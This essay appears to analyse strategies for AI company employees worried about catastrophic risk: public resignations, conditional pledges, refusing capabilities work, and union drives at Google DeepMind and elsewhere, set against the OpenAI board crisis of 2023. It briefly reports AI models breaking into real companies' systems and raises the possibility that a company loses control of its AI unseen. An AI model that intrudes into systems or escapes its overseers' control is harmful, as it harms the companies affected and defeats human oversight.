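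A secret count depends on trust in the person who keeps it. The lawyer has to check that signers work at the company, or a prankster could trigger the pledge with invented names. Some real signers may also back out when the names become public. If 40 of the 80 did so, the remaining 40 would still be enough to satisfy all of them. If 65 did, any of the remaining 15 who had wanted 20 others would have good reason to leave too.

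People may also not bother to sign a pledge they expect to fail. Economists have suggested paying signers if a pledge falls short of its target, so that signing is worthwhile either way. A few hundred dollars might persuade someone to fill in a form, but it would hardly matter to a researcher with millions of dollars in stock at risk.

Like a conditional pledge, an NLRB election counts support in secret, but it requires a majority of the votes. A conditional pledge can produce one large threat without a majority. But if the company gives in and then breaks its promise a year later, the organizers have to collect signatures again, this time from people whose names management already knows. A union that wins an election remains in place when its first contract expires.

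## The case for quitting in public

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic without waiting for colleagues to join him, and many people who share his fears think everyone in his position should do the same. The simplest reason is moral, and Mowshowitz gives it in his subtitle: "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He would also like people who stop to tell everyone else to stop. Helping to build such a thing looks to him like an act that is wrong whatever good may come of it, although he is not a deontologist and so doesn't usually judge acts that way. Someone who agrees doesn't have to show that leaving will slow AI down, just as an engineer who refuses to make landmines doesn't have to show that armies will have fewer of them.

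The other reasons depend on what a resignation achieves. A researcher who gives up a large salary and unvested stock to warn that AI may be dangerous is harder to accuse of advertising than a chief executive who gives the same warning. The researcher can also tell the public what people inside the company believe, and no longer helps the next model arrive sooner.

The argument about speed is the weakest of these for most individuals, because the company can usually hire a replacement. It is stronger for the rare researcher the company can't replace, and for a large group that leaves together.

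### Coxon's resignation and Bengio's appeal

Coxon had different complaints about his two employers. According to Nolan, he wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. His criticism of Anthropic is more awkward for Alexander because Plan C relies on companies like Anthropic staying ahead. Coxon had helped Anthropic do so and had concluded that it was reckless.

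The resignation informed the public, partly because of what other people said next. Besides Hubinger, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a thread in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Safety-minded staff had been saying such things to one another for years, and Coxon gave journalists a reason to report them.

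Others who quit can't count on the attention Coxon got. He resigned weeks after the public learned that AI models had broken into real companies' systems, and The Wall Street Journal covered his departure almost immediately, which probably took some preparation. A researcher who resigns on impulse and posts about it that evening may reach only a few thousand people who already agree.

There is also better evidence that Coxon got publicity than that he changed what the companies did. Both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the break-ins, but the break-ins and the wider alarm about them are enough to explain that. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

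Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August, and Coxon's post prompted Benton to explain why in public. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who want to do right but feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton took a job at METR, an independent organization that assesses the risks of AI systems. Benton argues that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that politicians are unlikely to restrain something they can't see.

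Benton's demands are milder than SURA. They include stricter reporting of safety incidents and near misses, and independent checks on whether companies meet minimum safety standards. Benton would count continued AI progress at today's pace as a possible win, because the companies are trying to go much faster. So people can quit and publicly explain why without believing that every company must stop at once.

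Bengio's October letter is more personal. He spent decades on deep learning and, by his own account, played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his work was harmless. After ChatGPT, he could no longer believe this. He asks researchers to consider whether they are deceiving themselves in the same way, and he quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people focus on their work and try to do their own part safely.

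He doesn't condemn those who stay, and he grants that having access to far more information and resources than the public is a real reason to do so. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, since it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He also rejects the companies' two main excuses, that China must not win the race and that each American company is the only one that would use the technology morally. He thinks neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely.

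Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He reports that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to this work. "What we and others like us lack is time, and people like you," he writes. He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to quit, but he also offers them somewhere to go, which most appeals to quit do not. His claim that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable is less convincing, because LawZero is building advanced AI too and can hardly promise zero risk.

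### Why Alexander thinks departures do harm

Alexander's definition of SURA, which Mowshowitz quotes in full, has three planks. Each concerns people or institutions that are "alignment-pilled", or convinced that alignment is a serious problem:

- An alignment-pilled company must stop, even if it expects its rivals to keep racing.
- An alignment-pilled employee should quit, whether the job is in alignment or capabilities and whether or not the employer is morally better than its competitors.
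- An alignment-pilled country, as the United States might one day be, should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects China to continue.

Alexander objects most to what is missing. As he defines it, SURA has no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway.

Alexander took the names Plan A, the global pause, and Plan C, the fallback, from *AI 2040*, which sets out several possible courses for governments and companies. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks Plan A needs a worried public, politicians who understand the problem, and technology for checking that nobody is cheating, while Plan C needs AI companies full of people who take alignment seriously. Quitting in public might help Plan A, but it removes the people Plan C depends on from the companies.

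The damage would be gradual. Suppose a safety-minded engineer leaves and the company hires someone about as skilled who worries a little less. One replacement makes no visible difference, but after a few hundred, fewer people object in meetings, the company admits less when a model misbehaves, and executives feel less pressure from staff to support regulation. Losing capabilities staff also hurts Plan C, because they keep the company ahead. By this reasoning, even Coxon, whose job was to make models more powerful, did some harm by leaving.

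Alexander expects Plan A to fail, so he thinks that Plan C accounts for a large share of the futures in which humanity survives. Resignations that make Plan A more likely could therefore do more harm than good if they make survival under Plan C even slightly less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A has a 20% chance of happening and that humanity's chance of survival is 90% under Plan A and 40% under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is then 50%. If a wave of resignations raised the chance of Plan A to 25%, it would improve the overall chance only if it lowered the chance of survival under Plan C by less than about three percentage points.

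Someone who thinks survival under Plan C is only 10% likely could find the same resignations worthwhile even if they halved that chance. People may therefore disagree about quitting because they disagree about how hard alignment is, even if they agree about what resignations do.

Alexander recognizes this. He thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is probably hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that quitting helps raise awareness and bring about a pause. He also argues that SURA reduces the chance of Plan A, so in his view the five-point gain in the example would be a loss.

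### Mowshowitz on doing both

Mowshowitz concedes more than his post's title suggests. He says Alexander's strongest point is the need for a fallback, and he agrees that Plan C would suffer if everyone followed SURA completely. He is also unsure how hopeless alignment is under Plan C, though he respects people who think it is hopeless.

Mowshowitz disagrees about what happens when a few more people quit. Alexander describes companies that have lost all their worried staff, but a researcher deciding whether to resign controls only one job. Mowshowitz says one more departure could help or hurt Plan C, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C. He accepts that the world as a whole should pursue both plans, but he doesn't think every person or group has to. Some people can prepare for a failure to pause while others resign and speak out loudly.

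He also thinks quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. The events of September support this, but Coxon's warning was much more powerful because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it as current employees. If they had left a year earlier, they would have been two more outside critics, though if Coxon had stayed, they might never have had an occasion to say so much to so many people. This is good evidence that people who quit and people who stay complement each other's efforts, as Mowshowitz argues, but not that everyone should quit.

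### A pause that one company can reverse

Irving answers the part of SURA that concerns companies. Alexander assumes in his objection that a company that stops alone leaves the race for good and gives the lead to whoever cares least. A company that follows Irving's plan loses some time but can rejoin with its researchers and something to sell. Irving also points out that Alexander admits, deep in "Against SURA", to attacking a weaker version.

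Irving's plan largely avoids the objection if the company can spare the lost time, but it may not be able to spare much. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects that Anthropic will probably end up with less than a month's lead to use for alignment research. A three-month pause would more than use that up. But such a short lead is an even bigger problem for Plan C, the fallback Alexander is asking people to protect, because it depends on the leading companies having time to make their AI safe before anyone catches up.

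A country could also pause and reverse the decision later. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. This plan combines the unilateral stop Alexander dislikes with the fallback he says SURA lacks.

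Lifland was responding to an essay that Dario Amodei had published the day before. Amodei wants to slow the frontier down but considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Alexander's second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Anthropic is the most obvious candidate, but Amodei, its head, doesn't seem to want a pause.

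Irving's reply is less useful to an individual than to a company, because a company can restart a training run, but a researcher who has resigned may not get the job back, let alone the stock. A researcher can agree with him that a company should pause even if no other company does, and still not know whether to quit a company that refuses to pause.

### Whether Plan C is just a race

Vitalik Buterin attacks the fallback itself, Plan C. In his summary, safety-minded companies first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

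Buterin compares this with a blunt post by an American technology entrepreneur who wants to win the race. He writes that the tone is very different but the two plans are functionally almost the same. Both rest on the reasoning that powerful AI is dangerous and "we" are the good guys, so we should build it first.

Buterin argues against this with a distinction from one of Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, "Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons". Asymmetric weapons work better for people who are right, while symmetric ones work equally well for anyone. Logical debate is asymmetric, because it is easier to argue well for something true, but violence is symmetric, because bad people can punch just as hard. Racing is also symmetric, since good intentions don't help a company train a more powerful model any faster. Buterin would rather people act in ways that would make the world better if everyone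 did the same, and if every company followed the first step of Plan C, they would all be racing.

The comparison is fair during the first step. After that, a company following Plan C is supposed to stop and use its lead to work on safety, while an ordinary competitor would keep going. So a lot depends on whether the company would stop with investors waiting and a rival a few weeks behind. No company has yet faced that decision, and employees would have to trust the executives to stop or find a way to hold them to the plan.

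Alexander replied on X, and Pace quotes the relevant section. Alexander accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to arrange a pause. But he writes that he never suggested people should press the better side to surrender if they try hard for a bargain and fail. He offers four comparisons. He thinks both American political parties are full of liars but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and he wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He hates war but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't want one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs. And he thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it because otherwise bad people would dominate the conversation.

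Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the main problem, which is that the better side is also building the thing that could kill everyone. In one of his alternatives, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government. A second group of citizens arms itself to seize power first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second group or arrest it as well. In another alternative, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, to stop a worse country from making the same threat.

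These analogies are better than Alexander's if a safety-minded company's AI is about as likely as anyone else's to cause a catastrophe. If it is much less likely to, then it matters a lot who gets there first, and Alexander's analogies are better. CA23 considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but thinks that its models are less misaligned in everyday use than OpenAI's and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. That gives Alexander some support, although good behavior in everyday use may be little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

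Pace's examples also take the view of somebody who could stop both sides, as a government could by arresting two militias. An engineer at Anthropic can't stop OpenAI. Pace's last example is closer to the engineer's position. In it, someone works on AI safety at a company that decides to build a doomsday device on the grounds that its people are more upstanding than its competitor's. Most people would quit that job, though Alexander would presumably ask what happens to the device after they leave.

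### Decker's reason for waiting

Decker agrees with Alexander about SURA, but mainly because he thinks the danger isn't near. He doubts that an AI would wipe people out for its own ends while there are too few robots to do their work. He also considers a sudden explosion in capabilities unlikely, because each new model has needed exponentially more computing power. If he is right, a company that pauses now wastes a lead that it will need later, when the danger is real and being cautious means giving up more. He cites GPT-2 as a precedent, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse, which looks rather silly in hindsight.

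Benton expects that AI agents smarter than any human may exist within a couple of years, while Decker estimates at least three. But even Decker's estimate isn't very reassuring, because a treaty or a major law could easily take that long. Someone who accepted Decker's forecast might still want to warn the public now.

Decker also thinks SURA makes its supporters less credible. If they believe decent people may not work at an AI company under any circumstances, the company has no reason to listen to them, because nothing it does will satisfy them. This is a good argument against shaming everyone who stays, but a weaker one against someone like Benton, who left with a list of things the companies could do.

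His last point is that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause until it is solved would never end. This uncertainty is also a problem for Plan C, because a company that stops to make its AI safe must at some point decide that the AI is safe enough, and it would be deciding in a hurry.

### Refusing capabilities work until fired

A researcher can also stay and refuse to do anything that makes AI more powerful. If a manager asks for help speeding up a training run, the researcher says no, explains why to the team, and carries on with other work until the company gives in or fires them. Some would go further and refuse all work until the training runs stop.

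Supporters of this strategy think that firing an employee for refusing to help build something would embarrass the company more than her resignation would. The firing would make a good news story, and an executive who wants to seem thoughtful about safety wouldn't enjoy explaining it to the rest of her team. Her refusal would also show colleagues that they can say no, and the company can't simply give her job to someone less scrupulous while she still has it.

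Management's obvious response to an employee who refuses work is to sideline her rather than fire her right away. A rich company can give her a harmless project and a pleasant title, stop inviting her to meetings, and wait. If she makes an unrelated mistake six months later, it can fire her for that. Coxon chose when to leave and what to say, but an employee who refuses work gives much of that control to the employer. US labor law may not help her if she turns down part of her job while drawing full pay.

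Outsiders can also see when someone quits, but it is hard for them to tell whether someone who stays is really refusing harmful work. A researcher who says she is may be telling the truth or may just like her salary, and she may not be sure which herself. Because the line between alignment and capabilities is blurry, she could decline to work on pretraining and then spend a year making the model follow instructions better, which would help the company sell it and pay for the next one.

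Refusal suits some people better than others. At least one researcher joined OpenAI already committed to avoiding capabilities work and managed to stay, although that person had an established reputation and an easygoing first manager. An alignment researcher whose assigned work seems useful has no particular task to refuse. Nearly all pretraining work is capabilities work, so someone in pretraining who refuses it is close to striking alone. Refusal would be much more powerful if 30 people on the same team did it on the same morning, because a company can't sideline a whole team and still train the model.

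### Where quitting and organizing meet

Quitting takes people, often the most determined ones, away from an organizing effort. Someone willing to give up a fortune over safety is the kind of person who would approach a nervous colleague or be the first to sign a letter. After several such people leave, the remaining employees may be more cautious on average, and managers may notice that their loudest critics are gone.

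An organized group needs some members who would leave, because managers have little reason to fear a threat that nobody would carry out. Former employees can also help the group by speaking to journalists without risking their jobs, holding the signatures for a pledge, or working somewhere like METR that can check a company's promises from outside. Coxon himself asked researchers whether they should put their heads down or "call for different conditions", and they could do the latter without resigning.

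The earlier invented example of a dozen researchers shows how a few departures might strengthen those who stay. Losing all 12 would cost the company $2 billion, and managers thought there was a one in four chance of it, so the expected loss was $500 million. Suppose three of them resign in public over a broken promise. If each was equally valuable, losing the other nine would cost $1.5 billion. If managers now think there is an even chance that the nine will follow, the expected loss is $750 million, and the nine have more power than the 12 did. If managers decide the three were unusually principled and still put the chance at one in four, the expected loss falls to $375 million.

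The nine can influence which of these the managers believe. They could announce on the same day that they will also leave unless the company keeps its promise by a certain date. If they say nothing, the managers may conclude that the problem was pay and offer everyone more stock.

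## The labor movement's case for organizing AI workers

Sofia Liguori, a theoretical physicist at Google DeepMind in London, took part in a union drive there and then publicly resigned over the company's military contracts, not the risk of human extinction. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that she thought the contracts lacked proper human oversight of automated systems that can kill people within seconds, and that she had become too ashamed to work for Google.

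Many people who want AI workers to organize have reasons like hers. They would want unions at AI companies even if superintelligence never came, because they think employees should have a say over weapons work, surveillance, layoffs and what happens to the things they build. Someone who came to the subject through Alexander's essay might gladly join such a union, but would find that its members mostly discuss issues other than superintelligence.

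### The union drive at Google DeepMind

At the end of April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter asking it to refuse classified work. The following week, staff at DeepMind's London office asked management to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their joint representatives. Recognition would commit management to bargaining with the unions.

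Only CWU members at DeepMind took part in the UK vote to unionize, as Nolan (2026) explains in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, and 98% of them backed the bid for recognition. Obsolete and others reported more broadly that DeepMind's UK employees had voted to unionize. The CWU gave no turnout or membership figure with the 98%. People who have already joined a union usually want their employer to recognize it, so the result is little evidence about the views of the rest of the office, which has at least 1,000 people.

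The organizers want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and the organizers want it restored. Their other demands are an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds.

DeepMind's history helps to explain why they want a union to press these demands. When Google bought the company in 2014, it accepted clauses saying that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. The board met once, in 2015, according to Obsolete. DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017, but stayed after Google raised their pay and stock awards and those of their staff. The written promises weren't enough when the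 people best placed to enforce them were a few executives whom Google could pay more. A union with hundreds of members is harder to win over privately, although unions do accept general pay rises.

The organizers say they may hold "research strikes" if Google refuses. Staff would avoid work likely to improve Gemini significantly, but would keep making minor updates so that managers didn't notice. Secrecy would protect the strikers, but managers are unlikely to make concessions to end a strike they don't know about. The organizers would eventually have to reveal the strike, or at least make managers suspect it. They have arguably started to do that by describing the plan to journalists.

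### How recognition works in Britain

Google refused voluntary recognition on May 19 but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. The CWU welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) and predicted a formal ballot of staff within months. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the two sides had 20 working days to talk and could agree to extend that period. If talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body that can order an employer to recognize a union.

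The CAC route had just become easier. Since April 6, 2026, a union no longer has to show beforehand that most of the workers are likely to want recognition. It also now wins a ballot with a simple majority of the votes cast, according to the British government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Previously, at least 40% of the bargaining unit, the group the union would represent, also had to vote yes. The union still needs 10% of the unit as members before it can apply, according to *Lowering the bar*, a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman.

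Steinhorn puts the London unit at 1,200 people, so 120 members would be enough for an application. If 500 people voted, 251 yes votes would win, whereas the old rule would have required 480. The organizers hope more than half of the office will vote, and they have good reason to, because managers at Google would know that a union with 251 votes had the active support of only about a fifth of the staff.

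The process can also stall. United Tech and Allied Workers, the CWU branch that DeepMind's staff have joined, has been seeking recognition for UK employees of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Those talks broke down over whether managers belong in the bargaining unit. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) announced a CAC hearing for October 29. A similar dispute could easily arise over DeepMind researchers who lead teams.

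Workers sometimes vote against union recognition, too. Rockstar staff rejected a recognition deal days after the studio launched Grand Theft Auto VI, Kerr (2026) reported on November 26 in *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*.

Even if the unions win at DeepMind, Google might not have to discuss the organizers' main demands. The company's lawyers argue that staff can negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. They have a point, because the recognition that the CAC can impose normally covers only pay, hours and holidays. The two unions named the same three topics in Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which asked employees of Google's main British company to support collective bargaining. Google could also agree to bargain over ethics, but the organizers would have to persuade or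 pressure it.

As of December 1, 2026, the ballot had not yet taken place. The organizers described management to Steinhorn as "timid" and reluctant to fight them too hard. They think part of the reason is Liguori, who published DeepMind's contract for researchers when she resigned. The contract bars employees for life from sharing negative opinions of the company, and DeepMind is now considering changing it retroactively. In early November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff in London had been complaining about legal limits on what they could say. If the organizers are right, Liguori's resignation has helped the remaining staff organize, but the organizers are not neutral judges of how nervous their managers are.

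*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has let recruiters from another union, Prospect, into its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Employees can now meet an organizer more easily, but the DeepMind drive may have to compete for members.

### What the Alphabet Workers Union has won

Google's American employees have had a union since January 2021, although it can't bargain for most of them. The Alphabet Workers Union is open to employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and to its temporary staff and contractors in the United States and Canada. It launched with a little over 200 members at a company with more than 130,000 employees. The founders didn't specify whether they would seek majority support, recognition or a contract (Fortune, 2021). The union's parent, the Communications Workers of America, already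 included people who act together without bargaining rights, such as public university employees in Tennessee.

Contractors were the first members to win bargaining rights. Workers at Google Fiber stores in Kansas City, officially employed by BDS Connected Solutions, voted 9 to 1 to unionize (Fortune, 2022). In December 2024, contractors who work on Google's help content through the consulting firm Accenture reached a deal that bans keystroke monitoring and requires the company to consider workers' feedback about software tools in good faith. The deal covers a tiny fraction of Alphabet's workforce, according to Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024).

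Google said it did not have to bargain with these contractors because it was not their employer. In April 2026 the NLRB found that Google had broken federal labor law by refusing to bargain over their second contract, according to CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. The Alphabet Workers Union called on Google to start negotiating instead of appealing to a federal court.

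The union has done less for Google's direct employees. When the company told staff not to discuss the Justice Department's antitrust case against it, the union filed a charge, and Google agreed that employees could talk about the case. NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers-CWA Members Win Free Speech Fight with Google* describes the agreement as covering all Google workers, so nonmembers benefited too. In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking for protection against layoffs. The petition had 4,500 signers, and more than 100 employees rallied outside Google's headquarters, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026).

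This record fits part of Alexander's argument. Contractors are easy to replace, so they need the law, and they have used it to win contracts. But the record fits the other part less well, because Google's engineers are expensive and hard to replace, yet their union has won them little more than the right to discuss a lawsuit. Alexander could reply that he means a dozen top AI researchers, who are much scarcer than ordinary software engineers, and that few of Google's engineers have ever threatened to leave together.

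### The Meta petition

In May 2026, more than 1,600 Meta employees signed the petition against the program that records how they use their computers. The Accenture contractors' ban on keystroke monitoring is close to what those employees wanted. By July, Meta had sent layoff notices to 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, according to ABC7 San Francisco. That implies a workforce of about 80,000, so roughly 2% of employees signed the petition.

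A record of how a skilled person does a job could help a company automate that job, which would leave the person with much less to bargain with. So although a signer might object to the program purely as an invasion of privacy, employees who want to keep their leverage, for whatever purpose, also have a reason to care about what their employer records. The contractors' contract forbids some of this recording, while the signers of the Meta petition can only ask the company to stop.

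### Why employees might deserve a say

Kate Andrias, a professor at Columbia Law School, makes the fullest case for organizing AI workers on these grounds. In *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too*, a New York Times essay published in May, Andrias (2026) argues that people who write the code and train the models can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can. Some fear military uses, and others fear the loss of jobs or privacy. If these workers have no power at work, she argues, the public loses the benefit of what they know.

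Tech unions are usually thought to be weak because employees are well paid and identify with their companies, but Andrias thinks the same culture can also push them to organize. Many chose their careers partly because they believed technology would do good, so they feel betrayed when an employer builds targeting systems for drones or uses its staff's expertise to train their replacements. Mazo and co-authors studied the same path from activism at technology companies to labor organizing. Google is one example, since employees protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018 and the Alphabet Workers Union followed in 2021. DeepMind's staff also went from signing letters to seeking union recognition.

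Still, most betrayed employees don't form a union. Andrias concedes that tech organizing "has not scaled", and that only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union. She partly blames American labor law, which lets employers delay for months or years. Consistent with this, half of the bargaining units that workers formed in California in 2024 still had no first contract by the spring of 2026, according to UCLA IRLE's *State of the Unions 2025* (2026).

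Andrias's best example of success is Hollywood, where writers and actors used strikes and bargaining to win rules on how studios could use AI with their scripts, voices and likenesses. It is a good precedent for Meta's employees, who also object to how a company uses their work. It is a weaker precedent for DeepMind's employees, because the writers were protecting their own jobs and income, while DeepMind's organizers want to decide which customers may buy a product, a demand employers tend to resist much more strongly.

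It is also unclear who should make such decisions. Andrias wants democratic values to govern AI instead of "corporate and military imperatives", but the public did not elect the staff of one London office. An American who supports the Pentagon contract could fairly ask why 1,200 people in Britain should be able to block it. The argument for worker power is strongest when employees reveal something the public doesn't know or refuse to take part themselves, as the demanded right of moral refusal would allow. It is weaker when they veto a policy that voters could change.

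### Tan, Redwine and Merchant on the companies' power

JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine see these disputes as part of a larger conflict between workers and the owners of technology companies. Their book, *Against Tech Oligarchy*, covers two decades of organizing, including strikes at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter and at The New York Times. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) introduces their argument that tech workers first campaigned against their employers' work for the military, the police and immigration authorities, and then turned to unions. In this account, the companies responded with austerity and authoritarian management to crush the movement.

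The interview's lesson is that organizers need methods that go beyond labor law and the concerns of a single workplace. Alexander makes a similar claim, that organizing doesn't require a government-recognized union, but for a different reason. He thinks top researchers are powerful enough to manage without the law, while Tan and Redwine have watched companies fight unions that tried to use it.

The journalist Brian Merchant distrusts the talk of extinction itself. Merchant (2026) recalls in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that the computer scientist John McCarthy admitted to inventing the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to raise money for a summer study in 1956. In Merchant's view, AI has depended on useful stories ever since. The latest is that AI may soon exterminate humanity, and he says leaders of the AI companies have encouraged it. He thinks this story is displacing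 Donald Trump's, in which AI is an instrument of American power, and that it leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit".

The survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites doesn't fully rebut Merchant's argument, because even sincere fear can make money for the companies that talk about it. If people believe a product is powerful enough to end the world, investors may well conclude that it is worth a trillion dollars. But a profitable warning can still be true, and Merchant's explanation fits a chief executive much better than an employee like Coxon, who gave the same warning when leaving the company.

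### Where Alexander and the labor movement part ways

Both sides think AI researchers have unusual power. DeepMind's organizers told Steinhorn they want a union before companies can claim to have automated researchers' jobs. They also said the company worries so much about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years.

The two sides want different things, but some rules would serve both. For example, a right to refuse projects on moral grounds could keep managers from sidelining an engineer who won't work on targeting software, or one who won't help with a training run she considers reckless. An independent ethics body could also investigate both engineers' complaints, if it had access to the evidence and the authority to delay a project.

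The overlap ends when a demand would stop the company from building more powerful AI. Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their bosses sign a Pentagon contract, but he doesn't expect them to turn companies away from their main goal, which he describes as making human workers obsolete. A company can survive giving up one customer, but a long pause would threaten its whole business. This is a serious problem for Alexander, because the labor movement could win much of what it wants from AI companies without making a catastrophe any less likely.

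Alexander and Lovely also disagree about how far to trust the people in charge. Alexander's Plan C requires the leaders of safety-minded companies to use their lead well. Lovely thinks nobody should ever have relied on individual conscience, and that promises with nothing to back them up are marketing. The best evidence for Alexander is Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms and was punished by the government for it, while Google and OpenAI accepted similar terms. This shows that it matters who runs a company. A union organizer could answer that Anthropic's employees were lucky that the company refused, and had no guaranteed say in the decision.

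One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people at Anthropic are more "Dario-pilled", meaning they have blind faith in their chief executive and the company's mission. The employee also said that some staff there were becoming interested in organizing anyway, partly because the company's governance could concentrate power. This account is secondhand and comes from someone at a competitor. But if it is true, people who like their chief executive may still want protection in case he changes his mind or somebody replaces him.

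The last disagreement is about who should belong. Alexander starts with a dozen researchers, who would have 1% of the votes in a union election at an office like DeepMind's. Andrias points out that AI also depends on contractors, data annotators, content moderators and cloud workers at many different firms, and she regrets that American law doesn't require employers to bargain across a whole industry. The Alphabet Workers Union tries to cover some of this range by admitting both contractors and engineers.

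A union of 1,200 might take months to agree on a demand, and it might settle on something milder than the dozen researchers wanted. But Google kept DeepMind's founders by offering them more money, and a dozen researchers with no obligation to anyone else could accept a similar offer. In a large union, members who would get nothing from such a deal could object to it. But most of those members might prefer job security to a pause in AI development, and would then vote against what the dozen had joined to achieve. Researchers who worry about catastrophe could join the union and also keep a smaller group with its own pledge to leave the company. They would then have to tell their fellow members which demands they would support with that threat.

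## Whether AI researchers can force a company to bargain

Alexander's plan depends on his claim that a company will want to negotiate if a dozen of its top researchers threaten to leave. Nobody seems to have publicly tried this at a frontier AI company to make AI safer. But employees of OpenAI and Google have put pressure on management several times since 2018. In one case they won most of what they wanted within five days, and in another about 50 people lost their jobs.

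Scarce skills explain only part of the difference. Drawing on labor relations research, *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) defines bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side if there is no agreement, and to avoid or absorb one's own. A researcher whose departure would cost her company $100 million still has little power if she can't afford to leave and her managers know it.

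### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, accusing him of not being consistently candid. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit that day, and so did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now its chief scientist. By Saturday the board was discussing Altman's return, so a few resignations and pressure from investors were enough to start negotiations. They weren't enough to win them, and on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive instead.

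By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The board was still willing to risk their leaving. By Wednesday, Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone, but Adam D'Angelo stayed, and neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back.

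Quitting usually costs employees money, which makes a threat to quit hard to believe, but Microsoft had greatly reduced that cost. By the morning after the firing, it had set up a subsidiary to hire anyone who left and buy their OpenAI shares. One of OpenAI's co-founders put the cost at about $25 billion, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026). *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged in court. Spread evenly over 770 employees, $25 billion comes to about $32 million each.

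The signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign", but added that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. That assurance seems to have mattered more than the cautious wording. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

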